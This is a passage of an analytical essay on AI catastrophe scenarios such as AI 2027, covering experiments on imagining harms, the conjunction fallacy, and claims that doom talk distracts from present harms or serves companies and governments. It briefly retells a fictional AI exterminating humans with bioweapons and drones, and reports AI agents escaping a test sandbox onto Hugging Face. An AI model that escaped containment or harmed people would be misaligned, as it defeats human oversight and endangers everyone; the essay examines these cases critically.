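The story makes an exception to the group's own test. According to Alexander, America "makes only good choices" in it, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves their interests. Kokotajlo had told a reader, in the comments collected by the AI Futures Project, that if a plan works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, "that's a mark against the plan", though not necessarily a fatal one. The exception is reasonably defensible, since any advice assumes that somebody will take it. But the story mostly assumes that a president and Congress would take it, which is the hard question for American policy. Another commenter complained that scenarios contain unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause or enforce anything. A reader of *AI 2040* similarly asked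 why the government in the story never simply takes over the AI companies, when voters might well like the idea.

### Noticing more kinds of harm

The evidence so far comes from people describing how scenarios helped them, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. They recruited 45 people, mostly students and professionals in technical fields, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 15. Everyone had to describe at least two good and two bad ways a health-related AI system might be used. One such system was meant to judge a patient's emotional state from video of the face.

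The control group started on the task after a short tutorial. A second group first read two stories of about five sentences each, one in which the system helps someone and one in which it does harm. The third group also worked with stories, but in a discussion with AI-simulated experts, such as a doctor and a research scientist. The researchers then sorted the harms people described into 17 types.

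The study measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is low when most answers fall into a few types and high when they spread evenly over many. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each type. Answers spread evenly over all 17 types would score about 4.1.

| Group | Harms described | Types named (of 17) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 7 | 2.329 |
| Stories only | 69 | 10 | 2.927 |
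| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.701 |

An entropy of 2.329 corresponds to about five equally common types of harm, and 3.701 to about 13. The groups described about the same number of harms, so the stories changed the variety of the answers much more than the quantity. In the control group, 79 per cent of answers concerned worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, or privacy. Economic loss and cultural harm came up only in the discussion group. The variety of benefits also rose, from 2.407 to 3.242 and then 3.868, so the stories did more than make people pessimistic, though one participant said that "the story shifted my focus to the negative aspect of things".

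This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Both story groups saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm, and their sessions lasted longer. The third group also had a moderator asking ethical questions, which might have helped even without a story. The fairest test is therefore to compare the control group with the people who only read the stories, and that comparison shows a gain of three types. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), and several types in the discussion group came from a single answer each. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect only during the session. They also used small, everyday harms, so the result may not carry over to a story about the end of the world.

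### Several stories instead of one

A vivid story might instead leave people unable to imagine any other future. The AI Futures Project calls this "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing a scenario, because people think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it. In the healthcare experiment, reading about both the success and the failure of one system didn't narrow people's answers, but most catastrophe scenarios describe only a bad outcome.

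The usual remedy is to publish several scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* supports this approach, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods yield reliable predictions, so a strategy should do reasonably well in several plausible futures. To develop its scenarios, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that might shape AI and cut them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of China's. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups.

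In two of the endings, AI progress has stalled by 2027 and a leading company bets on one enormous training run. In the Centre for Future Generations' "A bright winter", the run disappoints, the AI boom collapses, and people carry on using cheap, helpful tools. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and criminals use altered copies for a wave of hacking. A reader who compares them can see that the disaster depends on whether the training run succeeds, which nobody knows in advance, and on how companies and governments respond.

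A set of scenarios can still lean towards disaster. The researchers left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and they wanted to keep the number manageable. This is sensible for planning, but someone who takes the ten endings as a fair sample of the future will be too pessimistic about such models.

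Sets of scenarios work best when people use them to develop policies, because an official who has to try a policy in every scenario can't ignore any of them. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, built five scenarios from six uncertainties. It left out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what changes. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* used its own five scenarios to look for policies that would suit more than one future, and found twenty.

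Ordinary readers probably do remember only one scenario from a set. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them the leading company slows down. Yet the jasmi.news host, who likes the format, introduced it as a scenario about "how AI might doom humanity within a few short years". Even scenario writers shorten their own sets. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* reduces its ten endings to five in a summary. So publishing several scenarios answers the objection for planners, who work through all of them, but not for the much larger audience that hears about one. Kokotajlo hopes that more branches will help, and his team was working on two more when he gave the interview, but readers who have forgotten the second ending of *AI 2027* are unlikely to remember additional ones.

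## The case that scenarios mislead about likelihood

A reader who remembers only the worst ending of a scenario may think that ending is more likely than it is. Critics say catastrophe scenarios encourage this mistake because the details that make a story convincing also make it less probable.

### What each detail costs

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Every future in which both A and B happen is also one in which B happens, and B may also happen without A. The rule holds whether or not one event causes the other.

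A scenario comes true only if all its events happen, so its probability is the chance of the first event, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, a two-step story has a 64 per cent chance of coming true, a five-step story 33 per cent and, as in the earlier example, a ten-step story about 11 per cent. A reader may find every step of the ten-step story convincing, since each is the most likely thing to happen next, even though the story as a whole is unlikely. Even if each step is 95 per cent likely, the chance falls to 60 per cent after ten steps and 21 per cent after thirty.

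Scenario writers can accept all this, as Kokotajlo does for *AI 2027*. They and their critics disagree about what readers conclude from such a story, and the critics have some experimental evidence on this point.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than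 three times as high.

The forecasters made the same kind of error about oil. They put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 per cent. Students in British Columbia put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent. Other students, asked about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California, put the chance at 3.1 per cent.

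The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman thought the causal link between the two events was responsible. People find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break fairly likely, and that likelihood probably raised the estimate for the two events together, even though the invasion itself was improbable.

A motive can have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, students read about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. They ranked several things the police might discover by likelihood. When one of these was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent thought it likelier than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent when the description said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second version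 is less probable, because he might have killed the employee for another reason, such as revenge or self-defence. But the motive makes a better story, and novelists routinely supply motives like this.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nobody contradicted himself, and the figures don't show which group was wrong. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate was too low and the longer question corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman allow for this, saying that people overestimate events that fit a good story, underestimate those that don't, or both. Neither the invasion nor the break in relations happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which estimate was better, because events with a chance of half a per cent usually don't happen.

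The more charitable interpretation fails when people see both statements side by side. In the best-known version, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85 per cent judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy proper, in which one person breaks the rule in a direct comparison.

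Psychologists have also argued about how deep-seated the error is. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. The 1983 experiments partly support him. When students estimated the percentage of men in a health survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When other students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the error. That share fell to 11 per cent when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. So people can follow the rule if the question helps them picture the cases, but a story about one chain of events doesn't help them do that.

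Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that using them as the main way to judge probabilities could be "highly misleading". They also explained why a forecaster might prefer to be specific. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent is more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, though less likely to come true. It is reasonable to accept a lower probability in exchange for detail, provided the reader knows how much lower it is.

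### Working backwards from the ending

Mike Pearl, a journalist who had published his own book of hypothetical scenarios, objected that writers of speculative fiction start from an apocalyptic ending and work backwards, including only the steps that lead there. He wrote Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* in 2026, after members of the European Parliament had read *Europe 2031*, a story about a continent that falls behind in AI. He had told readers of his own book not to base decisions on it, but they told him that it scared them and asked him for advice.

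If a competent writer can make almost any ending believable, a believable story is weak evidence that its ending is likely. Suppose writers could produce a convincing story about 95 per cent of serious dangers and 90 per cent of negligible ones. A reader who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that some danger was serious, and then read a convincing story about it, should raise that estimate to about 10.5 per cent. Most readers probably raise it further. Counting stories can also mislead. Nine of the ten stories about the New Mexico plutonium site end badly, but readers can't infer anything about its safety from that, because the writers had to consider only failures.

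Pearl's objection applies less well to writers who begin in the present and ask what happens next, as Kokotajlo says he does. But these writers still pick one continuation at each step, and may pick the most interesting one.

Working backwards is also a respectable method in engineering. An engineer assessing a nuclear reactor can start from a meltdown, but she then has to list every cause she can find and estimate how often each occurs, while a novelist needs only one cause and no estimate. Pearl calls speculative stories "lies that can nonetheless clear away mental fog", especially when people talk about a prospect without considering how it would come about. He mainly objects to readers who treat these stories as predictions.

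### Pinker and the odds of extinction

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued for years that people take imagined disasters too seriously. In an earlier essay, he called disaster scenarios "cheap to play out". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published on 23 November, begins by quoting the extinction ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The remaining humans are in its way, so in mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones then kill the few survivors.

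Pinker stresses that this is "not just a thought experiment". Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker points out that Alexander gives no dates for it. He also notes that when the authors published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year (their mode), but that their medians, the dates by which they gave events an even chance of having happened, were somewhat later. The title therefore makes it easy to mistake 2027 for the date by which they expected the events.

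The AI 2027 story and Alexander's odds of extinction are separate claims, because the story includes bioweapons and drones while the odds cover extinction by AI in any manner. Pinker is sceptical of both. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that consumes human bodies as raw material. In an older article on doomsday fears, he wrote that risk assessments "fall apart" for highly improbable events in complex systems, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical post by Robbins (2026), quotes Pinker as dismissing Alexander's figures as "moods with decimal points".

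He has a point about false precision, although "between one in five and one in three" is not very precise. But his two complaints conflict. When he calls a scenario preposterous, he is also judging its probability, and he can't replay history to check that judgment either. If nobody can estimate these risks, he can't know that they are small.

We can't replay history, but we can check how earlier predictions turned out. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as technological disasters that many people expected to destroy civilisation, and observes that civilisation is still here. The article concedes that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves separate assessment. The record is also less informative about extinction than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. It is better evidence against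 forecasts of collapse or mass starvation, which would have left many survivors to report them. Some of the failed predictions were also partly right. After the First World War, a few writers warned that bombers would end civilisation by attacking cities indiscriminately. Bombers did later attack cities that way, but civilisation survived.

### The reply that there are many routes

Defenders of scenarios have a good answer to the conjunction rule, because a story may illustrate only one of many routes to the same outcome. Since P(A or B) ≥ P(B), an additional route can raise the probability of the outcome but never lower it. Suppose a disaster has ten independent routes, each with a 2 per cent chance. The chance that none occurs is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82 per cent, so the chance that at least one occurs is about 18 per cent. A critic who shows that one story has only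 a 2 per cent chance has therefore shown very little about how likely the disaster is.

The 1983 paper supports both the objection and this reply. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging by scenarios makes an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A reader of a vivid scenario could then overestimate the chance of that particular story and underestimate the overall chance of the disaster.

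Alexander's argument with Pinker shows how a person can drop a scenario's details and still worry about AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied to the charge that believers in AI doom misunderstand intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will exceed humans. This part of his argument "requires nothing more complicated", and it doesn't depend on drones or bioweapons. A shorter argument has fewer probabilities to multiply, but Alexander's needs more than superior intelligence to reach extinction. The AI must also do something that kills everyone, and people must fail to prevent it.

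The reply works when the routes to catastrophe really are different. A faulty radar and a border war are two fairly separate ways for a nuclear war to start. Both require countries to have missiles ready to launch, but countries already have them, so this shared assumption doesn't make either one less likely. Many AI scenarios share the much less certain assumption that someone will build an AI far more capable than people and then lose control of it. If that assumption is false, none of those scenarios can happen.

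The size of the effect depends on how likely the shared assumption is. Each row below covers ten routes, and each route has a 2 per cent chance overall. The routes are independent of each other once the assumption holds.

| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Chance of each route if it holds | Chance that at least one route occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 18.3% |
| 50% | 4% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.9% |
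| 2% | 100% | 2% |

A shared assumption with an even chance of being true hardly changes the total. One with a 10 per cent chance cuts the total by half, and in the last row ten stories give no higher a total than one. The total can never exceed the chance that the assumption is true, however many stories share it. Ten accounts of an AI takeover that differ only in how the AI kills people therefore add much less to the total than they seem to. A scenario in which terrorists use an obedient AI to design a virus adds more, because it doesn't require an AI that escapes control. In the dispute over *Slaughterbots*, Scharre's four assumptions all had to hold for the terrorist plot, but a government attack was a separate route that needed fewer of them.

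The result also depends on the estimate of 2 per cent for each route. If the true chance is 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one route occurring falls from 18 per cent to about 2 per cent. Writers usually make such estimates by imagining the route, so whatever inflated the estimates in Istanbul could inflate all ten.

Optimists can use the same arithmetic, because an AI takeover could be prevented in many ways. The technology might stall, governments might ban it, the AI might have no reason to harm anyone, or people might detect the danger and switch it off. If each of these has an even and independent chance of preventing a takeover, the chance of a takeover is only 6 per cent. But a single cause can make several safeguards fail. A race between two countries that made a ban impossible would probably also make companies careless about testing, which would raise the chance above 6 per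 cent.

### What a reader would need to know

Published odds of an AI catastrophe vary widely, partly because they refer to different events. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 people with good forecasting records and other experts gave a 2.1 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of the population by 2100, and 0.38 per cent for extinction. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless".

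Because the estimates come with dates and death tolls, the conjunction rule can show how far these groups disagree. Any disaster that kills most of humanity also kills at least a tenth of it, so the second group must think the worse disaster has at most a 2.1 per cent chance by 2100. The two groups could agree only if nearly all the danger came in the century after 2100.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) writes that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, requires any forecast to have a deadline and refer to something people can measure objectively. Extinction is an awkward case because nobody could check the forecast afterwards. Tetlock is now involved in a project where AI systems estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes, including ones that kill a thousand people. People will be able to observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them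 about the larger ones. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

If a story has an AI-designed virus kill 100 million people by 2040, its author should give the chance of an AI disaster that large by any route, separately from the chance of one involving a virus. She might say that out of 100 possible futures, eight contain an AI disaster of that size by 2040, and two of those eight involve a virus. Almost none would match the story in detail. Counting futures this way is artificial, but people seem less prone to the conjunction fallacy when they are given counts instead of percentages.

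She should also name any assumption that all eight futures share, such as that companies let anyone download their most powerful models, and say how likely it is. A reader who thinks the assumption half as likely could then halve the estimate. She could say which step she considers weakest, whether she chose the ending first, and what she left out. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, said it had dropped some futures for reasons other than low likelihood. Finally, she could list smaller events that should happen by, say, 2032 if she is right, so readers can revise their opinion before 2040.

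These numbers would still be guesses, as Véliz says. But readers who get no numbers will guess too, probably from how vivid the story was. A film-maker could hardly put any of this on screen without spoiling the film, but a campaign that shows the film could print the information on one page.

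## The case that scenarios distract from present harms or serve powerful interests

Even a scenario presented with an honest estimate of its probability might do harm, because readers may neglect other problems or a company or government may use it for its own ends. Critics make three claims of this kind about AI catastrophe, often without distinguishing them. They say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harms AI does now, that it helps companies advertise AI by making it sound powerful, and that it gives governments an excuse for emergency powers or excessive regulation. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

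Most of these critics write about warnings of human extinction in general. Their arguments apply to *AI 2027* because it spreads the same warning, but their evidence mostly concerns speeches, open letters and headlines.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to the harms AI causes now. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which Price criticised, argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, told Nature that industry leaders' letters were "essentially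 drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editorial called for the coming UK summit on AI to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) responded to this demand with "Sigh".

The argument returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for a slowdown.

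Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, said it hardly matters whether the executives believe their own warnings. She called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" and found its timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but thought the attention they received should have gone to fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes. He cited Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, for the view that extinction claims can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

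Ball also thinks the stories shift blame. People who picture a machine escaping may not ask who was responsible for containing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly sealed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Many news reports said the AI had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had run the test with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet.

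### What alarming headlines did to people's concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting any data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

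Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

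The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
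| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, about three of the 69 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On most measures they didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they slightly increased it.

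The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2. People who had read about threats to humanity thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. After correction the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which isn't enough reason to dismiss the result. A better reason to doubt it is that Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Study 3 was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Its published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is compatible with a drop of 0.2 points at most. The discrepancy might be due to chance, or to nationality, since half of Study 2's participants were British and none of Study 3's were.

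People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps they didn't take the existential statements literally, or the question about impact didn't measure what it was meant to measure.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could rate every danger nine out of ten, so the ratings don't show which concerns people would give up when space is limited, as on a newspaper's front page. The experiments also can't show the effect of years of coverage or of an absorbing film, because participants saw only five headlines in one sitting.

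### Money, experts and legislative time

A legislature can neglect deepfakes even if its members are no less worried about them. If a committee has time for four hearings on AI and spends three on extinction risk, only one is left for everything else. Surveys of the public would not detect this, so researchers also need to test the distraction hypothesis on budgets, appointments and laws.

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper that disputes one of the main arguments for that risk. This funding distracts from present harms only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on them. As evidence against the distraction claim, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023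 analysis by Grunewald in which organisations working on AI ethics kept getting funding while Google searches about AI's present harms held steady or rose. This evidence is also inconclusive, since funding for AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

The complaint about experts has more support. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) notes that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met AI industry leaders in 2023 to discuss existential risks. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports that in October 2024 the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns of extinction, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI.

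Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries because they are rich and powerful, with or without talk of extinction. They also point to a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Company heads signed it, but so did academics, politicians and philanthropists, so the concern extends beyond the industry. The range of signatories doesn't answer *Nature*'s complaint that the people AI has harmed weren't in the discussion.

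The legislative record mostly counts against the distraction hypothesis. California's legislature did spend time on SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential risk, and passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the opposite complaint to *Nature*'s, arguing that governments have been slow to act on the catastrophic threat.

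Data centres are another test of whether extinction talk distracts from present harms. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that it pushes aside questions about energy, water and labour. Yet they also report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, among others, have temporarily halted data centre construction, and that the subject became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections. The news covered extinction risk widely in the months before those elections, but voters and officials evidently still had some attention for data centres.

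Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from an AI's training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction, so a team working on one isn't working on the other. Other measures serve both purposes. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent an extinction threat.

Researchers could largely settle the question with grant records and committee calendars. They could count the hearings a legislature held on deepfakes or biased software before and after September 2026, and compare the change with that in a legislature where the warnings got less coverage. They could also check whether funders who took up existential risk cut their grants for work on present harms or found new money. To test scenarios in particular, they could ask people to read *AI 2027* and then divide a fixed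 budget among several AI problems. Participants would have to choose between problems, which the Zurich ratings didn't require.

### Danger as a sales pitch

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of doom help to sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Serazio argues that companies worth that much have to be selling something extraordinary. Customers may reason that software powerful enough to end civilisation can also do office work. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be true and still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not".

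Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar argument using the sociology of moral panics. In the standard account, politicians and newspapers exaggerate the threat from a group of outsiders, such as a youth subculture. Luccioni and LaCroix say that the people raising the alarm about AI are also selling it. They argue that the remedy would benefit large laboratories commercially, because licences and costly compliance rules are harder for small competitors to bear.

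Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence warnings caused the investment. They think the release of ChatGPT explains both the warnings and why funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They add that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually downplayed the danger. Frightening the public would be risky, since voters might demand regulation.

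The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because an AI's danger can imply quality. An AI that could defeat every government on Earth would have to be extremely capable, while making a cigarette deadlier doesn't make it a better product. The point about regulation is stronger, since the sales pitch works only if it impresses investors without frightening legislators into acting.

There is little direct evidence. Lennard, who suspects the companies of this kind of hype, notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though prices can fall over a few days for many reasons. Serazio studied more than 70 recent television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies therefore seem to sell convenience in their advertising to customers, although a warning might still impress investors.

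Critics have also questioned whether the executives mean what they say. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who believed the 2023 statement should immediately shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a reasonable challenge, but continuing to build AI doesn't prove that they are insincere. A chief executive may believe that AI could kill everyone, that rivals will build it anyway, and that it would be safer under his control. According to an essay in New Humanist, several AI leaders now seem to think this way. The belief may be sincere even though it is very convenient for them.

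None of this shows that the warnings are false. If a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. A listener should ignore it and look for evidence from people with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said he resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. The same reasoning applies to both sides of the debate. The reply to the distraction argument isn't wrong just because Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works for the Future of Life Institute.

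Critics who say that warnings of catastrophe help companies sell products or raise money would need evidence that buyers or investors respond to them. Researchers could show similar investors the same business plan, with or without a warning of extinction, and compare what they would pay. Kokotajlo's fear that companies will put *AI 2027* in their pitches is even easier to check, if investors will share the pitches they receive. Critics would need internal documents or testimony to show that companies use such warnings deliberately for this purpose.

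### Emergency powers and securitisation

Some critics worry more about how governments might use fear than about what companies gain from it. They draw mainly on securitisation theory, which explains how an ordinary political issue becomes a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars of the Copenhagen School developed the theory in the 1990s.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how an issue becomes securitised. Someone with authority says that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as a nation or humanity, and asks for measures that ordinary rules wouldn't allow. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes securitised, whether or not the danger is real. Otherwise the attempt fails. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the Guantanamo Bay detention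 camp as an example of a measure that was justified this way. An issue that stays in normal politics remains open to public debate and subject to the usual legal procedures, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains.

A catastrophe scenario could easily be part of such an attempt. In these stories, survival is at stake, little time is left, and the ordinary authorities often fail.

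The *New Humanist* essay warns that "fear can harden law into tyranny". Democracies may suspend freedoms out of fear and find that the damage remains after the fear passes. Hobson and Corry think the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 Vulnerable World Hypothesis shows where this leads. Bostrom considered how a civilisation might survive if its inventions became easy to use for mass destruction. They say his answer points to surveillance of the whole planet and policing before any crime is committed, and they fear that a small security elite would wield these powers in humanity's name.

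Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells show that much official writing on AI doesn't follow this pattern. They analysed 25 American texts and distinguished threat talk, which names an enemy and justifies emergency action, from risk talk, which calls for precautions. They class the 2023 extinction statement as threat talk, although it is one sentence long and proposes no particular measure. Three longer statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, also mention existential risk to humanity but recommend research and international rules rather than emergency powers.

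Threat talk was strongest in texts about national rivalry. A 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, refers to China 696 times. Passages about militarisation made up 10.67 per cent of what the researchers labelled in it, against 1.60 per cent in Biden's order. Passages about regulation made up 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. In 2024 another commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, an extraordinary measure that would speed up AGI development rather than restrain it.

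This is a problem for people who write scenarios to unite humanity against a common danger. The security scholar Nathan Sears, whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, found that past attempts to unite humanity in this way failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. Readers in government may take from a story only the part about the rival, a complaint critics have also made about *AI 2027*. But states' fears for their own security can occasionally help everyone. Such fears led states to give up their biological weapons programmes before they negotiated a treaty against such weapons.

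Another complaint is that catastrophe scenarios lead to excessive regulation. It differs from the complaint about emergency powers because a bad law can pass through every normal procedure. Peter Thiel, an investor in AI companies, was an early critic of regulation driven by fear. Swoboda and colleagues say less about excessive regulation than about distraction, and nothing about emergency powers, but they cite Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as proof that politicians can examine proposals about future risks critically. In the terms of securitisation theory, Newsom was an audience that did not accept the case for acting on a threat, as he thought the bill might burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation.

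Their other point is that existential risk strengthens the case for overseeing AI now. This answers *Nature*, whose editors feared weaker regulation, but Thiel could cite it as an admission of what he alleges. *Nature* and Thiel can't both be right about the overall effect of doom talk on the same rules, since one fears it will weaken them and the other complains that it makes them stricter. Luccioni and LaCroix avoid the contradiction by saying that the industry gets strict rules that suit large companies. The veto is a problem for their argument too, because the bill it blocked was aimed at the largest models, and the veto was meant partly to spare the companies that make them.

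The essay in *New Humanist* warns of abuse more than it documents it. It objects that the British and American governments set up AI safety institutes without an act of Parliament or Congress, but accepts that the institutes can only make recommendations. It judges that the European Union's AI Act does well on consent, due process and proportionality, but criticizes it for having no firm expiry date.

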